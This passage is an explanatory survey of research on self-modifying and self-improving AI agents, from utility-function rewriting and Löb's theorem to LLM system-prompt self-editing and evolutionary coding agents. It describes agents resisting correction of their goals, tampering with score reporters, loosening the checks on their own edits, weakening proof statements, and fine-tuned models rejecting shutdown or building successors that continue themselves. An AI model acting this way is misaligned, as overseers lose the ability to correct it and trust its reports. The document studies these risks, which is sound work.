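With γ = 0.9, the most it can get is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

Whether the agent wants to rewrite itself depends on how it values the future. In Everitt and colleagues' example, a chess-playing agent finds a bug that lets it replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. Suppose that, by the original function, the agent scores 0.6 per step if it keeps playing properly and 0.1 per step after the rewrite, because it would then play carelessly.

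| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge later steps | Policy it expects to be in charge | Value of no rewrite | Value of the rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Its present one | 6 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Its present one | Its present one | 6 | 6 |
| Realistic | Its present one | The one it installs | 6 | 1 |

Only the realistic agent has a reason to refuse the rewrite. The hedonistic agent makes it, and may then care mainly about stopping anyone from reversing it. The ignorant agent is indifferent because it doesn't foresee that the rewrite will change its moves. It might harm itself by accident, like a Mars rover that drives into a rock and damages its own computer.

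Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with a policy that maximizes expected utility, every policy it later adopts does equally well by the original utility function. Switching to a policy that would act worse after some observation the agent considers possible has lower expected utility than keeping the present policy, so the agent would not switch. The same reasoning applies to each later version. The agent may still accept harmless changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way. Its designers don't need to add a penalty for self-modification to the utility function.

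The theorem covers only the situations the agent reaches, and under it the agent keeps its original utility function whether or not that function is right. If the designers made a mistake in it, the agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent meant to learn its goals gradually may rewrite itself to stop learning. Exploration usually lowers expected utility, so an agent meant to explore may rewrite itself to stop. The chess agent could also tamper with the program that reports the score, since this changes what it observes without changing its utility function.

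### Four imperfect agents

The theorem also requires a perfect maximizer. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, keep the same model but give the agent one of four flaws:

- It chooses slightly badly. Its choice, which includes its choice of successor, can fall short of the best available expected utility by up to ε.
- It has a slightly wrong utility function, with an error of up to ε at each step.
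- It has slightly wrong beliefs. Its probability for any next event can be off by up to ε.
- It discounts slightly too heavily, using a factor γ that is lower than the correct one.

Agents with the last three flaws still maximize perfectly by their own standards. Tětek and colleagues measure the loss at step t as the gap between the utility the agent could still get from that step onwards and the utility it will get. They don't discount this loss for the steps before t.

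| Flaw | Largest possible loss | With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Suboptimal choice | min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)) | 0.01 at step 1, rising to 10 |
| Wrong utility | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 0.2 at any step |
| Wrong beliefs | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 1.65 at any step |
| Wrong discounting | depends on both discount factors | 0.84 at any step, if the correct factor is 0.91 |

A simple example reproduces the loss from wrong utility. Suppose one action is worth 1 per step and another 0.98, but the agent rates both at 0.99. It may then always take the worse one, losing 0.02 per step and 0.2 in total.

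Wrong beliefs can do more damage because one bad forecast may affect everything that follows. Suppose a machine earns 1 per step until it breaks, with future earnings discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step. Careful use never breaks the machine, but each careless step has a 2% chance of breaking it. An agent that believes the risk is 1% either way has no reason to be careful. If it is always careless, its expected discounted total falls from 10 to about 8.5.

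The impatient agent goes wrong when it weighs early rewards against late ones. For example, it might have to choose between two options. The first gives a reward of 1 per step for six steps, then 0.18 in the seventh. The second gives nothing for seven steps, then 1 per step forever. With the agent's discount factor of 0.9, both are worth about 4.78, so it may take the first. With the correct factor of 0.91, the first is worth 4.90 and the second 5.74.

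Self-rewriting doesn't increase any of these three losses, because the agent won't adopt a successor that it rates below itself, and its ratings are no less accurate at step 1,000 than at step 1. These safeguards don't apply to the agent with imperfect choice.

### How a small tolerance becomes a large loss

An agent that chooses slightly badly will accept any program whose expected total is within ε of the best. But at the start, a loss L that begins at step t counts only as γ^(t−1) · L. The agent can therefore accept the loss as long as

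L ≤ ε/γ^(t−1)

Its tolerance, seen from step t, has been divided by the discount factor t − 1 times.

| Step | 1 | 10 | 30 | 50 | 60 | 67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest expected loss | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.21 | 1.7 | 5.0 | 10 |

Tětek and colleagues construct an agent that comes close to this limit. It can take a good action worth 1 or a bad action worth 0, and each program it runs takes one action and installs the next program. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the first 66 programs take the good action and all the later ones take the bad action, so the agent earns nothing from step 67 onwards. Discounted to the start, the loss is only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, which is within the agent's tolerance.

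In this example, the agent accepts one distant disaster because discounting makes it look tiny, rather than getting gradually worse through a series of small mistakes. A fixed program could follow the same plan and have the same value at the start, so the agent doesn't need to rewrite itself. Tětek and colleagues rule this out for agents that can't rewrite themselves by assuming that such agents stay within ε of the best choice in every situation. The agent that rewrites itself has to meet this standard only at the start, because its successors might not apply any standard.

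This makes the suboptimal chooser much like the threshold satisficer. It can approve of a successor that keeps the same tolerance, but also of one that will abandon it in the distant future. It is therefore reflectively consistent but not reflectively stable. If every new program had to stay within ε of the best choice in every situation, the loss could never exceed ε.

### How much depends on the assumptions?

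These figures are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that typical agents would do so badly. They suggest studying agents whose errors are usually small but occasionally large, which might behave quite differently.

The limit on the loss at each step also applies to the average over what the agent might observe, so an unlucky agent can fail much sooner than step 67. Suppose an alarm has a one-in-a-thousand chance of sounding at the first step. The agent could install a program that does nothing useful from the second step onwards if the alarm sounds. The program would lose 9 in discounted utility in that case, but only 0.009 on average, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows it.

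The rate of growth depends only on the discount factor γ. If γ rises from 0.9 to 0.99 and the tolerance is still a thousandth of the maximum total, the limit reaches that maximum at step 689 instead of step 67. Improving the agent's choices helps much less. With γ = 0.9, reducing ε from 0.01 to 0.001 delays the collapse by only 22 steps.

If the agent gave equal weight to every step of a task with a fixed end, then by the same argument its expected loss would stay at or below ε throughout. But a small ε would be harder to achieve, because the agent would have to plan the distant future as carefully as the next step. Tětek and colleagues suggest that designers might use discounting because long-term planning takes too much computation. The problem matters to a designer who uses discounting as a shortcut but wants good results in the long run. A designer who really cares less about later utility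 can ignore it, since the loss counted from the start never exceeds 0.01.

The model also lets the agent make any rewrite at any time. Limiting the agent to small edits might only slow it down, because many small edits can add up to a large one. Telling the agent how large its errors can be may not help either. Tětek and colleagues point out that the agent would use the same imperfect procedure to reason about this information.

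The model omits outside correction, which could make the most difference. In the example with 66 good programs, an operator who restored the first program every 66 steps would keep the agent working perfectly forever. In general, restoring the original program loses at most ε, provided the original is still within ε of the best choice in the new situation. But the operator needs to keep a copy and be able to install it, and a later version of the agent might not cooperate.

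### Learners that outgrow their evidence

Tětek and colleagues assume that the errors in an agent's knowledge stay within a fixed limit. If an agent rewrites how it learns, its errors may exceed that limit. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) studies learners that can change their own models, update rules and hardware, and the rule they use to approve such changes.

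In one example, a learner separates two kinds of data points with a polynomial curve and raises the polynomial's degree whenever this improves its score on the data it has. But with 20 distinct points, a polynomial of degree 19 can match any labels, even random ones, so a perfect match is no longer evidence that the learner has found a real pattern.

The usual measure of this flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of examples that a family of predictors can label in every possible way. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-modifying learner keeps a general guarantee of learning from a finite sample if and only if the VC dimension of all the predictors it could ever reach, taken together, has a fixed limit. Limiting each version separately is not enough. A learner that holds one fixed rule at a time has no flexibility at any given moment, but it can fit any data if it can replace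 that rule with any other after seeing the data.

They propose that an agent accept an edit only if it passes two tests, or gates. First, the edit must reduce the agent's error on separate validation data by at least 2ε + τ, where ε now stands for the possible sampling error and τ for the real improvement required. The sampling error counts twice because it can affect the scores of both versions. Second, the new version must stay within a family of predictors with limited flexibility, which the designer fixed before looking at the validation data.

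With ε = 0.03 and τ = 0.02, for example, the measured error has to fall by at least 0.08. With high probability, every accepted edit then reduces the true error by at least 0.02. If the initial error rate is 30% and the best predictor in the family has a 10% error rate, the agent can accept at most ten edits. This guarantee doesn't weaken as edits accumulate, because the allowance for sampling error covers every predictor in the family at once.

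The guarantee covers every possible source of data, so a learner without it may still do well on the data it meets. The guarantee also assumes independent examples from a source that doesn't change, which is a poor assumption for an agent whose actions alter its surroundings.

If the agent can edit the gates, it has a reason to loosen them whenever they block a change it would otherwise make. A second set of gates could protect the first, but the agent might edit those too. Wang and colleagues suggest making the gates impossible to change, having an outsider enforce them, or requiring every edit to them to preserve the same limit on flexibility. They don't claim to have solved this regress. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) concludes that an agent that can change how it learns, or which edits it accepts, may keep performing well in the short term while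 human feedback has less and less effect on it.

### Early tests on language models

The ε of a language model is unknown, but researchers can test how models respond to chances to revise themselves. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt, and tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4. Lucassen and colleagues expected that long tasks would require models to get better at stepping back from failing plans. They worried that a model with this habit might also reconsider the goals it had acquired in training, and drop them.

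In one test, the models had to solve quadratic equations by factoring, which did not work on the equations they were given. The researchers interrupted the models at intervals to ask whether they should change their approach. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched approaches, but GPT-3.5-turbo did not.

In another test, the models said which of two cards they would rather have in the game Dominion, for every pair in a set of six. The researchers then looked for cycles, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. GPT-4 had far fewer cycles than GPT-3.5-turbo. When shown one of its own cycles, GPT-4 chose to remove it every time, while GPT-3.5-turbo did not. Lucassen and colleagues took this as weak evidence that more capable models are more inclined to revise unstable preferences, but called the results very preliminary. Models also may not treat their goals the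 way they treat preferences between cards.

### Models that rewrite their own instructions

*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) tests this more directly. Six language models released in 2024 and 2025 rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each started with an empty prompt, drafted a new one and tried it out in conversations. It could then adopt the draft and go on to another round, or declare that it had finished. In each run, the model was told to make itself better, to make itself happier, or to do whatever it liked. Most of the 54 runs had a limit of 20 rounds.

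Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 stopped on their own in all 18 of their runs, often after one to three rounds. GPT-4o stopped on its own in only one of nine runs, and when Stroganov extended one of its runs, it was still revising after 101 rounds.

Stroganov tested whether the edits were improvements by generating new answers to the models' own test questions under the old and new prompts. The same model, running under the old prompt, then picked the better answer without knowing which prompt had produced each one. A verdict counted only if it stayed the same when the answers appeared in the opposite order. The table covers the runs in which the models were trying to improve themselves. It omits Gemini-3 Pro, which was no longer available for the comparison.

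| Model | Comparisons | New prompt better | Old prompt better | No reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 7 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Grok-4 | 20 | 4 | 4 | 12 |
| GPT-5.1 | 18 | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| GPT-4o | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 |

GPT-5.1 made itself worse more often than better. Its prompts grew from about 800 words to 2,400, and the judge tended to prefer the shorter, more concrete answers the model gave under its older prompts. The Claude models did better mainly because they stopped early. Most of their gains came from the first edit. In the six comparisons involving their later edits, two showed improvement, two showed decline and two showed no difference. Even a first prompt beat having no prompt in only 9 of 16 comparisons.

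The models also ignored sampling error, the mistake that Wang and colleagues' first gate is meant to prevent. In 631 notes explaining their edits, tests and decisions to stop, no model considered that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. None repeated a test to check. An agent that makes this mistake will accept some harmful edits because they happened to test well.

Stroganov compared each prompt only with the one before it, so these comparisons do not show whether errors compound. Twenty edits that each make no detectable difference could still add up to a large one. To find out, Stroganov would have had to compare the last prompt with the first.

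The values stated in the prompts were fairly stable. Honesty, clarity and curiosity each appeared in a majority of every model's runs. But in 22 of the 54 runs, the model at some point dropped all the words for at least one of four core values: honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty. One Sonnet run ended with the eight-word prompt "Truth over performance. Curiosity as pleasure. Thinking together." A model can leave out the word "helpful" and still be helpful, since its training also shapes its behaviour and these edits could not change its weights. The experiment is therefore a mild test of self-modification, because an agent that could retrain itself would have less keeping its behaviour stable.

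### What a model tries to preserve

Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent protects its utility function. A language model might protect something else, depending on what it takes itself to be. In *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, Hao and Ho (2026) trained five open-weight models on statements that "I" refers to one thing: the model's weights, its running process, its model family, its goal or its preferences. The statements expressed no wish to preserve any of these.

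The researchers then described proposals that would replace or end each of the five things without affecting how well the model did its work. On average, models became more likely to reject the proposal that would end whatever they had learned to identify with. The rejection rate rose by 52 percentage points for the running process, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for the preferences and 8 for the goal. The models often became more willing to accept changes to the other four.

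Hao and Ho also asked the models to configure a more capable successor. In 96% of cases, the original models chose a successor that would follow the human operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences did so in only 41% to 46% of cases, and in 43% to 48% they chose to train the successor as a continuation of themselves. Models that identified with their weights or running process, which a successor could not share, still chose a successor that would follow the operator in about 85% of cases.

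A small amount of training that never mentioned self-preservation was therefore enough to change which successors a model said it would build. But these were single answers to hypothetical questions, and the models could not act on their choices, so the experiment does not show what they would do if they really controlled a successor's training.

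## Can an agent trust a successor that it cannot predict?

The chess agent in Everitt and colleagues' example refuses a harmful rewrite because it can foresee how it would play afterwards. It could not foresee the moves of a successor that plays better. If you could work out every move a stronger player would make, you could play those moves yourself and would be just as strong. So an agent that wants a cleverer successor has to approve the design without knowing what the successor will do.

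MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares's *Vingean Reflection*, calls this the Vingean principle. Yudkowsky's *Vingean reflection* illustrates it with Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew how it searched the tree of possible games, which gave them good reason to believe that it would try to win and be good at it.

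Fallenstein and Soares argue that the usual model of expected utility maximization violates the principle. In that model, an ideal agent calculates the expected utility of building a successor by working out what the successor would do in each situation, which a bounded agent can't do. They therefore study agents that reason about their successors through formal proofs. They think real agents are unlikely to rely entirely on proofs, but consider formal proof the best available model of abstract reasoning.

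### A machine that waits for a proof

The best-known design of this kind is older. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worthwhile. The name refers to the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how a formal system can express statements about itself.

The machine starts with an ordinary problem solver, which may be poor, and a proof searcher. It also has a list of axioms that describe its hardware, its initial code, the time its computations take, what the designer knows about the environment, and the utility function. The searcher tries out pieces of rewriting code until it proves a *target theorem* about one of them:

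U(run the rewrite at time t) > U(leave the code as it is at time t)

The machine then checks that time t has not passed, waits for it, and runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

If the machine keeps its present code, it continues searching, so the right-hand side includes the value of any better rewrite it would find later. Suppose the present code is worth 10 and rewrite A is worth 12. If the machine would soon find rewrite B, worth 14 after the delay, then the target theorem for A is false and the machine should wait for B. If finding B would take a million years, the machine should switch to A.

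Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem follows almost directly. It states that if the axioms are consistent, any rewrite the machine makes has higher utility than waiting for an alternative. A proof about a rewrite also covers the later rewrites the new code makes, so Schmidhuber concludes that all the metalevels collapse into one. This answers the regress of deciding how to decide, but only relative to the searcher the machine starts with, so the theorem does not guarantee that the machine finds the best program its hardware could run.

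Consistency is also a weak requirement. A consistent set of axioms can describe the environment wrongly, and the machine could then prove that a harmful rewrite is an improvement. The designer needs true axioms and a utility function that accurately represents what the designer wants.

Schmidhuber acknowledges that the machine must ignore every improvement it can't prove. Gödel showed that any consistent system of axioms that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, and a machine with limited time and memory will miss many of the provable ones. But some proofs may be easy, because the machine only has to show which of the two utilities is higher. If a rewrite doubles the speed of part of the searcher and takes almost no time to install, the machine may be able to prove the rewrite worthwhile without calculating either utility.

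The initial search runs in rounds. In round i, each candidate program for generating proofs gets a number of steps equal to 2ⁱ times its prior probability. The search therefore takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest suitable program needs, but the constant can be enormous. For example, a program with a prior probability of 2⁻²⁰ that needs 1,000 steps doesn't get enough time until round 30, by which time the search may have used about two billion steps.

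### Löb's theorem

A proof that a rewrite is good must cover what the new program will do. If the new program also acts on proofs, the old one seems to need the principle that whatever the new one proves is true. Martin Löb's 1955 theorem shows why this principle is hard to establish.

A formal system consists of axioms and rules of inference. A proof in the system is a finite list of statements that a computer can check line by line. Proofs are strings of symbols, which numbers can encode, so a system T that includes enough arithmetic can express statements about its own proofs. □φ means "T has a proof of φ".

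By Löb's theorem, if T proves □φ → φ, "if T has a proof of φ, then φ is true", then T proves φ itself. So if T proved □φ → φ for every statement φ, it would prove every statement, including false ones. The proof of the theorem uses a sentence ψ that means "if T has a proof of ψ, then φ".

1. Suppose T has a proof of ψ. Given what ψ says, T then also has a proof of □ψ → φ.
2. T also has a proof of □ψ, because it can check the proof of ψ.
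3. Together these give a proof of φ. T can carry out this reasoning itself, so T proves □ψ → □φ.
4. By assumption, T proves □φ → φ. So T proves □ψ → φ.
5. That is exactly what ψ says, so T proves ψ, and therefore also proves □ψ.
6. From steps 4 and 5, T proves φ.

Now let φ be "0 = 1". If T proved "if T proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", it would prove that 0 = 1. So a consistent system cannot prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. More generally, T can prove "if T proves φ, then φ is true" only if it also proves φ.

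### Why an agent that needs proofs cannot approve its equal

In *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff apply this to self-modification. A property "tiles" if each agent in a chain of successors passes it on to the next.

Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and takes an action only if it has a proof in T that the action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that uses the same rule and T. The agent can prove that the successor won't drain the reactor unless T has a proof that draining it is safe. To conclude that the successor is safe, the agent must also prove that if T has such a proof, draining the reactor is safe. By Löb's theorem, it can prove this only if it can already prove that draining the reactor is safe. If T proved the same conditional for every action, it would prove every action safe,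 including blowing up the plant.

The agent also can't prove that the successor will never find a proof that some unsafe action is safe. An inconsistent system proves everything, so showing that T can't prove even one statement would show that T is consistent. The agent could separately prove that each of the successor's possible actions is safe, but then it would be doing the successor's thinking in advance. Restricting the agents to short proofs doesn't solve the problem, because a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length.

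So an agent that requires a proof of safety may be unable to approve a successor that uses the same rule. By this test the rule is not reflectively consistent, even though T may be perfectly reliable. The Gödel machine avoids the problem for some rewrites because it only compares two programs. If a rewrite makes the same decisions sooner, the machine may not have to prove that those decisions are good. The problem returns when the new program will make different decisions, because the old one then has to determine whether they will be better.

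Löb's theorem can also create trust. Suppose two programs play a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each cooperates if it finds a proof that the other will. The programs can prove from their source code that if there is a proof that both cooperate, both will find it and cooperate. By Löb's theorem, they can then prove that both cooperate, so both do. This works because a proof of cooperation causes cooperation, whereas a proof that draining the reactor is safe does not make it safe. The programs' code can differ, provided each searches long enough.

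### Ways round the obstacle

The simplest solution is to give the successor a weaker system. Let T₁ be T plus the principle that whatever T proves is true, let T₂ be T₁ plus the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₁₀ can trust a successor that uses T₉, but that successor can trust only one that uses T₈. After ten rewrites, the last agent uses T and has no such principle left. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* calls this loss of mathematical strength the undesirable result of the most obvious way to build successors.

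Another proposal is to guarantee safety only for the next κ steps, where κ is an unspecified whole number. The agent then needs its successor to guarantee safety for only κ − 1 steps. Every version can use the same system, but no version proves that its successors will be safe forever.

Fallenstein and Soares showed in their earlier work on self-reference that naively letting each version trust the next without limit can lead to the *procrastination paradox*. Suppose an agent has to press a button but can choose the day. On Monday it reasons that Tuesday's version will act only if it has a proof that some version will press the button. Monday's version trusts Tuesday's proofs, so it concludes that the button will be pressed and that it need not press it itself. Tuesday's version reasons the same way about Wednesday's, and so on, so no version ever presses the button.

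An agent could also give up certainty and reason with probabilities. Demski and colleagues credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that Löb's theorem doesn't apply to such agents, though Armstrong didn't show that they would trust their successors. *Understanding Trust* sketches positive results for agents that maximize expected utility, including several versions of updateless decision theory. But the standard theory doesn't allow an agent to be uncertain about mathematics, and an agent that expects its successor to think better needs a theory of how beliefs improve with thinking.

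### Probabilities that improve with thinking

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives such a theory for beliefs about mathematics. It describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities each day, while a slow process produces proofs. The paper treats the probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true, so a probability of 30% means that anyone can buy or sell a share for 30 cents.

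An algorithm is a *logical inductor* if no trading strategy computable in polynomial time can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited amount. Suppose the algorithm keeps charging 15 cents for shares in statements of the form "the nth digit of π is a 7", for ever larger n. A trader who sells one share in each statement pays out $1 on about a tenth of them, and so makes an average of 5 cents a share. A logical inductor can't keep overpricing the shares like this forever. If no efficient method predicts the digits any better, its prices approach 10 cents.

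The same argument gives a form of self-trust. If the price of a share is 40 cents today and will predictably be 60 cents next month, a trader can buy now and sell then. So a logical inductor's prices must eventually take account of any change in them that an efficient trader could predict. Roughly, if Pₙ(φ) is its probability for φ on day n, and m is a later day, then

Pₙ(φ | Pₘ(φ) > p) ≳ p

where ≳ means that any shortfall shrinks to zero as n grows. If the inductor learns that it will later give a statement a probability above 80%, its present probability should be at least about 80%. Ulysses lacked this kind of trust in the beliefs he would have on hearing the sirens.

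The condition can't be exact, because of sentences like "on day m, my price will be at most 50 cents". If the later price is above 50 cents, the sentence is false, so an inductor given that fact should assign the sentence a probability of 0, not 50%. Garrabrant and colleagues' theorem avoids this paradox by blurring the threshold. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) describes this as giving today's beliefs only limited-precision access to future ones. With a blur of one cent, for example, a later price of 50.3 cents counts as only 30% above the threshold. The inductor's price for the paradoxical sentence settles so close to 50 cents that it hardly counts as above the threshold.

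This is trust in the same algorithm after more thinking, so it gives no direct reason to trust a redesigned successor. Garrabrant and colleagues say that their algorithm uses its resources inefficiently and doesn't choose what to think about, which leaves out the metalevel problem. Most of its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) likewise finds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner would need for a given task.

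The logical induction criterion guarantees even less for an agent with a fixed lifetime. Changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. So an agent that will run for ten years could have absurd beliefs every day and still meet the criterion, as long as its beliefs would have been sensible afterwards.

### Following advice that keeps its promises

An agent with a theory of belief still needs a way to choose actions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) judges an agent by how it learns from a long series of decisions. Each hypothesis specifies an option to take and a predicted reward. Roughly, a rational agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high rewards come true.

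An agent could use this criterion to assess a successor without predicting it. Suppose the agent earns 6 per decision. One hypothesis recommends doing whatever program S chooses and predicts a reward of 8, and another recommends doing whatever program R chooses and predicts 10. If the agent earns 8 whenever it tries S and 5 whenever it tries R, it should come to rely on S without having to know why S makes its choices or prove anything about them.

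This only works if the agent can try S for one decision and then take back control. If R disabled the agent during R's first trial, the agent could not test anything again. The criterion therefore suits an agent that often asks another program for advice much better than one that permanently gives up control.

The criterion also allows very slow learning, because "infinitely often" by itself sets no deadline for finding the better program. An agent that tests S on its 10th, 100th and 1,000th decisions, and so on by powers of ten, tests it infinitely often, but only six times in its first million decisions.

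Oesterheld and colleagues also consider several such agents that interact. They prove a folk theorem, a type of result showing that many different strategies can be stable in a repeated game. Agents that all satisfy the criterion can therefore settle into different ways of treating one another, and an agent that knows its successor satisfies the criterion can't tell from that alone which of these to expect.

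### Approving successors by testing them

Engineers who build self-improving systems mostly rely on tests. In *A Self-Improving Coding Agent* (2025), an agent built on a language model edits its own code. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), the system runs each version on a set of benchmarks and uses the best one to make the next round of edits. One part of that version reviews the archive of earlier attempts and proposes a change, and another part writes it. The agent's score on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, rose from 17% to 53%.

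The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025) also tests its rewrites instead of proving that they help, but it doesn't build only on the best version so far. It began with one simple agent, which used the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and had tools only for running commands and editing files. In each round, the system picks parents from an archive of agents, and each parent edits its own code to produce a child. The system adds suitable children to the archive and discards the rest. A version that looks mediocre can therefore become the ancestor of a better one.

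The method relies on the idea that editing an agent's code is itself a coding task, so an agent that gets better at coding should also get better at improving itself. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which researchers at KAUST introduced later in 2025, questions how far a score shows this. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* explains that it judges an agent by its *clade*, a biologist's word for an ancestor and all its descendants. A small invented example shows how the two measures can disagree:

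| Agent | Its own score | Its two children's scores | Whole clade |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 and 8 of 20 | 26 of 60 (43%) |
| Y | 8 of 20 | 12 of 20 and 13 of 20 | 33 of 60 (55%) |

X has the higher score, but Y is the better ancestor. X might have added routines for the kinds of problem in the benchmark, which raise its score but make its code harder to change. Y might have written a tool that records Y's failures. The tool doesn't help Y solve more problems, but Y's children can use it to find out what to fix.

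Luck can also mislead a system that picks the top scorer. Suppose 50 versions can each solve 40% of problems, and each is tested on its own random sample of 20 problems. There is a 95% chance that at least one of them scores 60% or more. If that version becomes the next parent, its children will probably score lower than it did, even if the edits it made to produce them did no harm.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine estimates a success rate for each clade from all its members' results. To choose the next parent, it uses Thompson sampling: it draws a plausible rate at random for each clade and picks the clade with the highest draw. A clade with few results has a wide range of plausible rates, so it is sometimes picked even if its early results were poor. The machine's designers prove that, under certain assumptions, an agent that knew the true value of every clade could do what a Gödel machine does.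 This makes sense because the target theorem also takes into account what later rewrites will achieve. In practice, the Huxley-Gödel Machine has to estimate each clade's value from the descendants produced so far.

Later systems change how agents produce or compare their descendants. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share their experience, and the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) uses comparative evolution, according to its subtitle. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while working on a problem.

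None of these systems needs Löb's principle, because they test a successor instead of proving that it reasons correctly. But someone has to run the successor first. If a coding agent fails in an isolated test environment, the system can delete it. A test is less useful if a single failure could do lasting damage, or if the successor would behave differently outside the test.

The Darwin Gödel Machine also doesn't have to evaluate changes to its own selection procedure, because its agents can't edit the code that chooses parents and maintains the archive. Its designers suggest allowing such edits in future work. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) reports that two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, let agents edit the procedure that modifies them. An agent with that freedom might find better ways to improve itself, but it might also weaken the checks on its own edits.

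### Proofs are cheaper, but "better" is hard to define

Until recently, one practical reason to prefer tests was that proofs about real software took too much work. The proof for seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines of code, took years of expert effort. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries from their compiled code. The project also exposed bugs that people had missed for years.

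The proofs concern fuzz tests, which normally feed a library large numbers of generated inputs to see whether any causes a crash. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved 239 of these test programs finish without a crash, a memory error or a failed assertion. The result holds for every input under 64 megabytes, on a formal model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Testing could not establish this, because the number of possible inputs has more than a hundred million digits.

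Proofs like these could help an agent approve some rewrites. It could prove that a successor never crashes, never exceeds its memory, or gives the same answers as the old code, all of which have exact definitions. A Gödel machine also needs a definition of "better" and axioms about the world in which the successor will act, and proofs that take less computation don't supply either.

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) explains that a valid proof can still mislead if the formal model does not match the program. Researchers asked Claude to model the part of the Etcd database that keeps its copies in agreement. Claude produced essentially a textbook version of the algorithm, which passed every check but had little to do with Etcd's code. Formal models written by leading AIs scored nearly 100% for syntax but only about 46% for matching the real system.

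The formal statement may also differ from what its author meant. In one of Tolmach and Klaus's examples, an AI system had to formalize the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51 (the correct value is 45). The system made x a whole number, and since no whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, the claim became provable. Tolmach and Klaus warn that an agent rewarded for completing proofs has an incentive to weaken the statement it is supposed to prove. An agent trying to install a successor could weaken its definition of "better" in the same way, for example by adding a condition that no real environment meets.

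Sometimes the agent doesn't need a general definition, because it can check each answer. An agent that can't factor 82,717 can still multiply 181 by 457 to check a successor's answer, and it can run a proof checker on a proof it couldn't have predicted. It doesn't need to trust the successor's reasoning, as long as it keeps control of the checker and uses only answers that pass. It can't do this for advice on running a company or designing a further successor, because it may take years to find out whether the advice was good.
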